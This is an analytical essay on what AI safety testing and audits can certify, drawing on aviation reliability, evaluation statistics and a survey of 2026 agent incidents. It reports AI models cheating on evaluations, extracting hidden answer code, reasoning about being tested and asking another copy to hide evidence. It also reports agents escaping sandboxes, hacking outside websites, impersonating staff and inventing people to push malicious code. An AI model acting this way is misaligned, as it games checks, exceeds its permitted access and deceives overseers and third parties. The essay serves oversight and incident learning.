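Aviation regulators sort failure conditions by severity. A failure condition is a dangerous state caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all flight controls. It counts as catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning it is not expected to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of that type. The usual target is about one occurrence per billion flight hours.

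The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the arithmetic. All of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each gets a hundredth of that allowance:

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

*AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guide, describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. The target is therefore partly arbitrary too, but it gives engineers a number to design to. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 90 million hours in total. A failure condition that just meets the target would have about a 9% chance of occurring at least once in that time, which roughly fits the FAA's definition in words.

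Nobody can confirm such a rate by flying. A hundred test aircraft in the air day and night would need more than 1,100 years to log a billion hours. Engineers test the parts instead and calculate the rest. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems and can land safely with either one. If each system fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is:

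1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

A manufacturer can check each system's failure rate with a few hundred thousand hours of testing and service, but it could never observe the combined rate directly, so the calculation depends on the failures being independent. If engineers can't show that several failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure. It also tells manufacturers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however reliable, and to make sure the result isn't catastrophic. The 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor shows why that principle matters.

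Multiplying failure rates doesn't account for design mistakes. If both hydraulic systems contain the same badly designed valve, they may fail together. To address design mistakes, the FAA relies on "development assurance", meaning planned checks that the people building a system have found and corrected errors in its requirements, design and implementation. These checks give confidence in the work but don't produce a failure rate. For some emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead of a probability, because too many factors affect how an evacuation goes. Throughout its guidance, the FAA describes numbers as a complement to engineering judgement.

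AI developers can copy only some of this. A trained model has no separate parts with known failure rates to multiply, and developers can't trace its behaviour to written requirements as engineers can with aircraft software. The FAA's approach to evacuations suits AI much better, because a regulator can require safeguards such as a staged release even if nobody can calculate how likely a disaster is.

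### Setting a numerical limit for AI

If a regulator applied aviation's one-in-a-billion limit to each run of an AI model, a model run a billion times a day would be allowed one catastrophe a day on average. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case is much stricter, at a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster per year. For a model run 365 billion times a year, that is about 3 in 10 billion billion per run.

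No test could come close to verifying that rate, and a single run is probably the wrong unit of exposure. Somebody planning an attack would use a model many times, along with other tools and their own knowledge. A yearly limit on the harm from the whole system makes more sense, but a developer can't show it has met that limit by counting test failures.

Aviation engineers can start with a tolerable accident rate and work out the requirements for a particular part. For AI, there are proposals for tolerable levels of risk and plenty of tests of what models can do, but little connects the two. For example, nobody knows what score on a biology test corresponds to a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster. Developers therefore rely on capability thresholds as a proxy for risk.

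In 2024, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that an AI system was safe. Its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described a comprehensive set of risk and capability thresholds as part of a "gold standard" for decisions about frontier AI. The institute had begun to work on some of these thresholds by mapping the routes from a capability, such as writing code, to a harm, such as an attack on infrastructure. It had been testing models for only about a year, so the results that evaluators published in 2026 are a better guide to the current position.

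The lack of a settled standard doesn't permanently rule out certification. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, point out that regulators have changed what they mean by a safe car. The industry first concentrated on drivers' mistakes. Attention then shifted to protecting occupants in a crash, and European rules later added protection for pedestrians and cyclists. People could measure each of these without a complete definition of safety. AI is harder because a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, but a regulator could still start with a few well-defined harms.

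### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose testers run a system n times and it never fails. Its failure rate may still be above zero, since they may just have been lucky. If the chance of failure on each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

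(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all n runs without failing.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 10,000 checked trials a day |
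|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Under an hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 820 years |

A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so a tester who wanted to show a failure rate below one in a million would need about 4.7 million trials with no more than that one failure.

Two 1993 papers applied this kind of reasoning to software that people's lives depend on. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Engineers testing 10 copies at once would wait more than 114,000 years, on average, to see one failure, and 114 years even with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about the limits of testing. *Software Reliability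 and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their paper alongside an international standard, IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing but notes how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

Butler and Finelli also looked at two possible shortcuts that might tempt AI developers. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the failure rate of one program fell from 98% of inputs after one fix to less than 0.1% after six. If the trend had continued, engineers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years to show up. An AI developer who patches every failure its testers find may see new ones appear less and less often, which is a good sign but weak evidence about the rarest failures.

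The other shortcut is to build several versions and have them check one another. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 separately written versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli note that programming errors come from human reasoning, so no physical law makes them independent.

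The same problem arises when a developer uses one AI model to monitor another. If each misses one dangerous request in 1,000, the pair might miss only one in a million. But if both models learned from similar data and tend to miss the same requests, the pair could miss close to one in 1,000. A second model is still worth having, but multiplying the two rates is justified only with evidence that the failures are independent.

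### Why clean AI trials prove even less

Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can copy a model and test thousands of copies at once. They could run 3 million trials in much less than a year if they could check the answers quickly enough. But the 3/n calculation also requires varied trials that resemble real use, and those are harder to get.

The runs all use the same model, so repeating a trial may add very little evidence. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 prompts 1,000 times each and reports 3 million clean trials. If failure depends mainly on the prompt, the developer has effectively tested only 3,000 cases, which supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. Even 3 million different prompts would have the same problem if they all came from one team with the same idea of what could go wrong.

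A test result also applies only to the version tested. The AI Security Institute lists changes after release that might require new tests, including web search, longer inputs and further training for a particular field. Outsiders can also change what a model does by building new software around it. A strict statistician would restart the count after each important change, so a developer that updates its model every few months would never finish a 300-day test. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

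Some users also deliberately look for an AI model's weak points, unlike the weather an aircraft must withstand. If one prompt in a million gets past the model's safeguards, a random test will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it. The failure rate for ordinary users is still worth knowing for risks such as wrong medical advice, but it is close to useless as a measure of how well the safeguards resist a determined attack.

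The 3/n calculation doesn't hold if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Any number of clean trials would then show only how it behaves in tests, as the official emissions results did for Volkswagen's diesel cars. This is a practical concern, because METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR didn't report that this awareness made the model behave better, and the model cheated openly on many tasks, which suggests it wasn't trying to look safe.

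METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour, which suggested the company would notice worse behaviour. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, since penalising bad thoughts could teach a model to hide them. But the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

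A better test record could mean that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding problems, and a certifier couldn't tell which by running more tests of the same kind. According to METR, evaluators can't settle the question with traditional tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### How reliable current evaluations are

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much a result can depend on one scoring decision. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

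| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Each method is defensible. A model that cheats hasn't done the task as set, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, so this could understate its ability. Discarding the attempts avoids having to choose how to score them, but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. If a law had set a limit of 40 hours, the model would have complied under only one of the three methods.

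METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may well have been right, but it was a judgement by experts who had set aside their own main measurement. It also wasn't fully independent, since OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and hadn't changed its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

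Simpler tests have problems too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that developers widely used to compare models. Three experts reviewed each problem before it went into the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests, for example, rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned.

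Those 82 or so flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set. A model that solved all the remaining problems would therefore score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, which suggests that the answers had been in the training data. Flawed tests lowered scores and memorization raised them, and the total score doesn't show how large either effect was.

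In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer test called SWE-bench Pro, but by July it had withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks were broken, some because they rejected good solutions and others because they accepted incomplete ones. The top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that top score must have come from broken ones. A regulator that had written OpenAI's February advice into law would have needed to change the law five months later.

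There is little direct research on whether different evaluators reach the same result, and the evidence is mixed. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had the same suspicious tasks reviewed by AI agents working with a researcher and, separately, by experienced engineers. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, while the engineers judged 249 to be. The two groups largely agreed about the kinds of fault but not about how common some of them were. For example, the engineers found tests that checked too little in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

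Scores themselves can be easier to reproduce. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's reported result for GPT-5.4. It also published its hardware settings, because these can affect the score. But two organisations can get the same score on a test that measures the wrong thing. Weidinger and colleagues say a mature science of evaluation needs consistent instruments and results that carry over to the real world. They report that, by the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with it.

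Evaluations still have value. METR caught the cheating, OpenAI found the flaws in tests that had made its own models look better than they were, and both published what they found. OpenAI also says that AI models now make faults in tests easier to find. Fields usually improve their measurements in this way, but certification requires tests that already work at the time of inspection.

### What is ready for standards

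Evaluators can adopt standards for reporting an evaluation before the evaluation itself is reliable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The team drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the checklist, a report should state which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were switched on and how many times they ran the test. It should also say what result would have shown the model to be dangerous, how humans did on the same questions and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant.

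These details can change how a reader understands a score. If the testers left the safeguards on, a model may have scored low only because it refused to answer, and an attacker who got past the safeguards might find it far more capable. Where publishing a detail would be dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to an independent body that can confirm it in the report.

An auditor could check most of this list today, because the items are either in the report or missing from it. McCaslin and colleagues say the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. METR's three estimates show the difference. METR explained its scoring, gave its uncertainty and said what the results couldn't support. This stopped readers from trusting the 11.3-hour figure too much, but it didn't make the measurement reliable.

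Security controls, which already looked like the best candidate for strict rules, can also be checked well enough to support fairly specific standards. Inspections and attempted break-ins can confirm that a company has the protections it claims, though they can't prove that those protections would stop a skilled government agency from stealing a model's weights. Inspections can also confirm that a company keeps ordinary documentation, such as records of who approved a release and what evidence they saw.

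*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes to bring such checks together in a single scheme. Auditors would get secure access to information that companies don't publish, and would use it to verify the companies' claims about safety and security. They would look at the whole organisation, including models that only its own staff use. The scheme has four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

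| Assurance level | What it offers | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | More reliance on what the company tells the auditor | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to private information and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions that the auditor takes on trust | Not yet feasible |
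| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels are useful because they stop a company from presenting a brief outside review as a thorough one. The scheme also suits products that keep changing, because every finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically if an important one stopped being true. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture at intervals, review major releases and incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily.

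If companies choose and pay their auditors, they can look for a lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contracts to prevent this, along with disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. It also calls for a separate body with the power to remove an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or could sell such services, so they have some interest in the idea's success. But they acknowledge how far current practice falls short and list "checkbox" auditing among the main dangers.

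The biggest limit on certification is that an auditor can verify a company's evidence more easily than its conclusion. Suppose a company says its model can't help an untrained person make a biological weapon. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the tests it describes, on the right version, and reported every result. Whether those results justify the claim depends on how well the tests represent a real attempt and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability. In 2024, the AI Security Institute said it had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out anything close to what a well-motivated user might achieve.

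### What an auditor could certify today

The following division is a judgement based on this evidence. It assumes that the auditor has good access to the company.

| Claim | Evidence an auditor could use | Status today |
|---|---|---|
| The company has the security controls it describes | Access records, inspections, attempted break-ins | Certifiable for a stated date |
| It ran the tests it reported, on the version it named | Test records and repeats of a sample | Certifiable |
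| Its evaluation report is complete | Comparison with a reporting standard | Certifiable |
| It followed its own safety framework before release | Decision records and staff interviews | Certifiable, if the framework is specific enough |
| The model makes a defined error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests | About 3,000 varied, representative requests with no such error | Certifiable for one version and one kind of use |
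| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Evaluations and attempts to bring out its full ability | Expert judgement |
| Its safeguards will withstand determined attackers | Attacks by skilled testers | Expert judgement |
| It will behave as well in use as it did in tests | Monitoring and access to internal systems | Expert judgement, with no reliable test |
| The yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10 million | Models of how a disaster could happen | Expert judgement, and impossible to confirm by testing |

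The claims an auditor could certify are mostly about the company's conduct, while the public cares more about the claims lower down. A certificate that simply called a model "safe" could therefore mislead people. A better certificate would name the claims the auditor checked, the version they apply to, and the date or event that would end their validity.

Evidence that a model is dangerous can be much stronger than evidence that it is safe. If an untrained tester can complete a task that stands in for a hard step in making a weapon, but only with the model's help, one clear demonstration may be enough to justify delaying the release. If the same tester failed, that would show much less, because someone else might succeed with a different approach. Regulators can therefore act on a bad result today, even if they don't accept a good result as grounds for certification.

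Any realistic test will also miss some rare harms, as happens in medicine. Weidinger and colleagues describe how an American system for reporting vaccine reactions helped reveal that the COVID-19 vaccine could cause heart inflammation. Health officials then issued a warning and changed their advice on doses for boys and young men. The vaccine's approval was still useful because the authorities kept looking for harm afterwards and could change their advice. An AI certificate would also need to be backed by incident reports, since a model can have thousands of times more users than test runs.

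## What AI incidents show about repeated and one-off failures

Since no test can rule out rare harms, developers and regulators also have to learn from the failures that get past their tests. They can learn more from failures that repeat, because investigating a one-off failure may do little to prevent the next accident. Most of the failures that remain in airlines and railways are one-offs, and there were enough AI incidents in 2026 to examine whether the same is true of AI.

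### Why accidents in very safe industries rarely repeat

In the early years of flying, pilots sometimes crashed because they forgot to lower the landing gear. Higgins uses this example in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* to explain how aviation learned from accidents. Once investigators understood the mistake, the industry installed a warning system. For the same accident to happen today, a pilot has to forget the gear and the warning has to fail. If each happened independently once in 10,000 landings (an invented figure), both would happen together once in 100 million landings.

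After decades of such fixes, most of the remaining accidents are coincidences. The systems engineer Robert Machol, quoted by CAUSEweb, said that most accidents in well-designed systems combine at least two unlikely events in the worst possible way. Suppose an airline has 20 hidden weaknesses and any three of them together would cause a crash, which makes 1,140 possible combinations. Preventing only the combination behind the latest crash leaves the other 1,139, but removing one weakness altogether eliminates 171, or 15% of the total. A one-off accident is therefore still worth investigating, but the investigation prevents much less than the landing gear warning did.

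Past accidents also become a poor guide to future ones. Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, counted 23 fatal collisions, derailments and similar train accidents in Norway between 1962 and 2011. These killed 81 people, 46 of them in two accidents, in 1975 and 2000. By 2011, the long-term trend implied about one fatal train accident every six years. At that rate, it is largely chance whether a particular decade includes a disaster, so a decade without one doesn't show that the railway has become safer.

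Norway's railways tried to fill the gap by collecting reports of lesser incidents, such as trains passing stop signals. The number of reports rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. Elvik and Voll give three possible explanations: hazards were getting out of control, staff were catching hazards earlier, or staff had become more willing to report them. The data couldn't show which was right. There were also about 500 incidents for every accident, so managers might start to treat the reports as routine. Amalberti and colleagues warn that in very safe systems people may stop reporting altogether, because the reports no longer seem relevant.

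Raw counts of AI incidents are just as ambiguous. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That could mean developers were losing control of their models, had started looking harder for incidents, or had begun counting smaller ones. The causes of particular incidents are more informative than the total.

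### The main cases of 2026

The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 involved agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own using tools such as a web browser. The incidents happened while companies were testing or training the agents, before customers used them. Companies usually do this work in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from everything else.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Inc. Russia reports that the agents had a practically impossible task. OpenAI said the main model involved was an internal one running with reduced safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face said the agents reached only five datasets of customer content. METR's *Brief independent investigation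 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Four developers separately announced breaches that all traced back to Irregular, a contractor that tests models' hacking abilities before release. In one of its tests, the instructions described a simulation, but models could reach the live internet. Irregular had also invented a company name for the test without noticing that it matched a real web domain, and a few models attacked the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the mistake to a human oversight.

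The consequences varied by developer. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Google's model broke into three companies' systems and Meta's hacked an outside service. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic also breached real systems in Irregular's tests.

Outsiders brought other cases to light. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tried to hack three public data providers in May and June, including an Australian government health agency. It links at least some of the agents' wider activity to OpenAI. California sued OpenAI in November and listed Australian government websites among the incidents. Its complaint also says that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside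 chatbot. No court has yet tested these allegations.

In October, AI agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The testing company Trajectory Labs had given them the impossible task of finding the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* identifies the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It reports that about 40 agents sent more than 36,000 requests in three hours, and some posed as Epoch employees. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says the agents accessed no private data.

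The last column of the table is a judgement about whether the general cause was already known or had already occurred elsewhere.

| Case | Developer of the model | General cause | Harm | Had the cause appeared before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test breaches, May | Anthropic | Internet access in a supposed simulation | Outside systems breached | It affected four developers through one contractor |
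| Test breaches, May | Meta and Google | The same fault at Irregular | An outside service and three companies' systems breached | It affected four developers through one contractor |
| Australian health agency, June | Probably OpenAI | Agents got around limits on internet access | Attempted hack | Yes, in similar activity from March |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Near-impossible task, reduced safeguards, weak isolation | Intrusion, with five customer datasets accessed | Partly, though the scale was new |
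| AI Security Institute tests, July | Anthropic and OpenAI | Open internet access, and a hard task that was sometimes misconfigured | Attempts to deceive real people, but no resulting harm found | Yes, though some of the behaviour was new |
| Training run, September | OpenAI | Weak isolation and no automatic stop | Unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot | Yes, at Hugging Face |
| Epoch AI's website, October | Reportedly Google | Impossible task and open internet access | Intrusion attempts and impersonation, but no private data accessed | Yes, in the AI Security Institute's tests |

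### What 10 runs in 122 can show

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published unusually full figures for its case. It gave agents based on seven models a hacking challenge inside simulated networks, and ran the challenge 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet:

10 ÷ 122 = 8.2%

The average doesn't show the large differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions, both in a single run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, so it must account for the remaining nine runs.

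| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts, materials and instructions online that later agents found and used. If the runs had been independent, the true average under these conditions would probably lie between about 4% and 15%. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI could therefore reasonably describe the same events as one incident, 10 bad runs or 19 unsanctioned actions.

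The 8% does not belong on the scale of fatal risk that runs from Himalayan climbing to airlines, because nobody died in these runs and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Reading it as a 1 in 12 risk of death would wrongly make AI look more dangerous than climbing several of the world's highest mountains. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Converting its figure into a risk of death would require knowing how often such actions happen in ordinary use and how often they kill, and nobody knows either.

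Irregular reports an incident rate below 1 in 10,000 in its advanced simulations, more than 800 times lower than AISI's. The two organisations used different tasks and instructions, so the gap doesn't show that Irregular's tests were 800 times safer. Readers can learn very little about a model from an incident rate unless they also know the test conditions.

The AISI case is still alarming, because people stopped the worst attempts and no technical barrier would reliably have done so. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and a member of the public who received suspicious code opened it in a secure environment, but a developer can't count on every stranger to be this careful.

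### Are AI failures still repeating?

Last summer's AI incidents were a good guide to the autumn's, which would be unlikely if AI failures were one-off in the way that airline accidents are. After its July incident, AISI warned other evaluators about open internet access and said that near-impossible tasks seem to push models towards transgressive solutions. Both conditions were present in October. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, introduced the news of AISI's incident with "It happened again." That incident was partly a repetition too, since it began nine days after Hugging Face had disclosed its own.

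Any two accidents look alike in a vague enough description, so a fairer test of similarity is whether one precaution would have prevented both. Blocking access to the open internet would have kept Irregular's models away from the real domain, prevented the actions that AISI recorded, and probably prevented the first attempts on Epoch's website. But real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model can do. Evaluators can instead allow only the connections a task needs. AISI already had such controls in all its other evaluations and could use them to fix this one.

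OpenAI's escapes are harder to prevent, because its agents got out even though the company had tried to isolate them. Still, it seems possible to learn from them. California says in its complaint that OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. If that is right, the monitoring worked but the system lacked an automatic stop, which engineers know how to build. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI says it has since added more ways to stop dangerous tasks and a 24-hour response team.

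There were also earlier warnings. Cable and colleagues found that agents were getting around restrictions on their internet access from at least 6 March, four months before the attack on Hugging Face. It isn't clear how much of this OpenAI knew at the time, but the case resembles Three Mile Island, where nobody had passed on the warning from a similar fault at another plant.

Irregular's case fits this reading least well because it looks like the rare combination of failures that causes an airline accident. It required a coincidence of names, an open connection and a poorly protected real website, and the attacks usually came hundreds of steps into a run. But the open connection was an ordinary weakness that also appeared elsewhere. The coincidence of names could recur too, because people keep registering new domains and a safe name may not stay safe. Irregular recommends checking names before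 each run, a precaution about as basic as a landing gear warning.

The evidence is probably skewed toward similar failures, because most of these cases come from tests of hacking ability or from a few developers that published what happened. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 incidents of losing control of its agents, although it had told investigators about more than 80. The unpublished incidents might be more unusual. The public cases, though, are mostly failures that AI developers could learn from, and developers haven't yet removed the common causes.

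### How AI can still fail in unprecedented ways

An AI developer could accept all this and still expect unprecedented failures. One-off accidents became the majority in aviation only after airlines had removed the ordinary causes. One-off failures could dominate in AI before it becomes safe, because each new model may be able to do something no earlier model could.

AISI's incident shows how an old weakness can allow a new kind of behaviour. Its staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and they say they didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The new models made the test arrangements dangerous, and agents tried to manipulate real people, which AISI had never seen before in its tests.

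These two routes to an unprecedented failure require different kinds of learning. Aircraft and airline procedures change little from one year to the next, so after a strange accident investigators have time to look for weaknesses that could combine differently to contribute to other accidents. They should be slow to write a new rule for the exact sequence of events, which will probably never recur. Near misses are valuable because accidents are so rare, and a lesson from ten years ago is often still useful.

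A failure that comes from a new ability is often the first of many, because later models will usually have that ability too. AISI's agents invented identities in July, and Trajectory Labs' agents posed as Epoch's staff in October, less than three months later. Describing the July behaviour as a one-off failure would have been a mistake. With failures like these, a fast response matters more than a deep investigation, so evaluators need to hear about a new behaviour within days. Developers also need to reconsider old precautions before they test each new model, because a long record of safe runs with last year's models is little evidence that those precautions will still work.

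Many copies of a model can also fail together, which makes the record even more misleading. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure each day. If the copies fail independently, the company will see about one failure a day and will soon have hundreds to study. But if all the copies share a weakness that the same rare event sets off, all 1,000 will fail together about once every 1,000 days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but with the shared weakness the company has a 69% chance of going a year without any.

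The agents in the Hugging Face attack could communicate, so they didn't need an outside event to trigger them all. AISI's agents passed help to later ones, and Tom's Hardware reports that Trajectory Labs' agents also exchanged methods. Testers therefore can't assume that agents run separately will fail independently.

If a failure involving thousands of copies of a model might be catastrophic, the developer can't wait for it to happen and then learn from it. The developer has to limit the damage beforehand, for example by releasing a model in stages or by restricting how many copies can reach the same outside system. It can also study small versions of the problem. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", which seems fair, since hundreds of agents cooperated but reached only five customer datasets.

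### Who reports and investigates

Aviation has several ways to learn about problems before anyone dies. Higgins, a professor of aviation, describes how American airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 and agreed not to compete on safety. They share data from ordinary flights and look for worrying trends, such as aircraft approaching a runway too fast. Anyone working in the system can also report a problem anonymously and without punishment. After an accident, the NTSB investigates. It is separate from the FAA and can legally demand evidence.

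Higgins suggests a similar body for AI, and a button that would let users report unsafe answers to both that body and the developer. These reports could reveal problems with released products, but they would not have caught most of the 2026 cases, which happened inside tests that no user could see. For those cases, a record of what agents do during tests is a better equivalent of flight data.

The technology for keeping such records largely exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models while they run, and found that 15 already had commercial technology behind them, but that this readiness depends on the cooperation of the company running the model. Records of how the public uses AI also raise privacy problems that flight data doesn't. Test records raise fewer, but Irregular points out that its agents are supposed to behave like hackers, so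 an alarm for suspicious behaviour goes off all the time.

AI's closest equivalent to an accident investigation so far is the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried it out. Redwood Research says OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way, and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. METR (2026) pointed out gaps in the first data, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set in mid-August.

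The inquiry was useful partly because its findings differed from another account. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the solutions to their test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. A developer that accepted only Hugging Face's explanation might hide the answers more carefully without making the agents any less interested in the scoring system. If there had been only one internal report, nobody outside OpenAI would have known that the agents' aim was in question.

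However, unlike an accident investigation agency, the three people relied on data that OpenAI chose to share. The company could have refused them access, or stopped cooperating when the findings became embarrassing. It has since started a pilot scheme that gives METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Some secrecy is reasonable, but investigators need to be able to examine a model outside the agreed list if the evidence leads to it.

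Laws have begun to require developers to report AI incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a system for reporting harm because even perfectly designed policies can't prevent all of it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

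Both laws concentrate on severe harm, while aviation also learns much from events that hurt nobody. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer, but not if the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover most of the 2026 cases. The EU's rules may cover more, because the code of practice that accompanies the Act also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, and the attack on Hugging Face might qualify. An agent's failed attempt to break into a website probably would not, although an airline would want to know about a comparable near miss.

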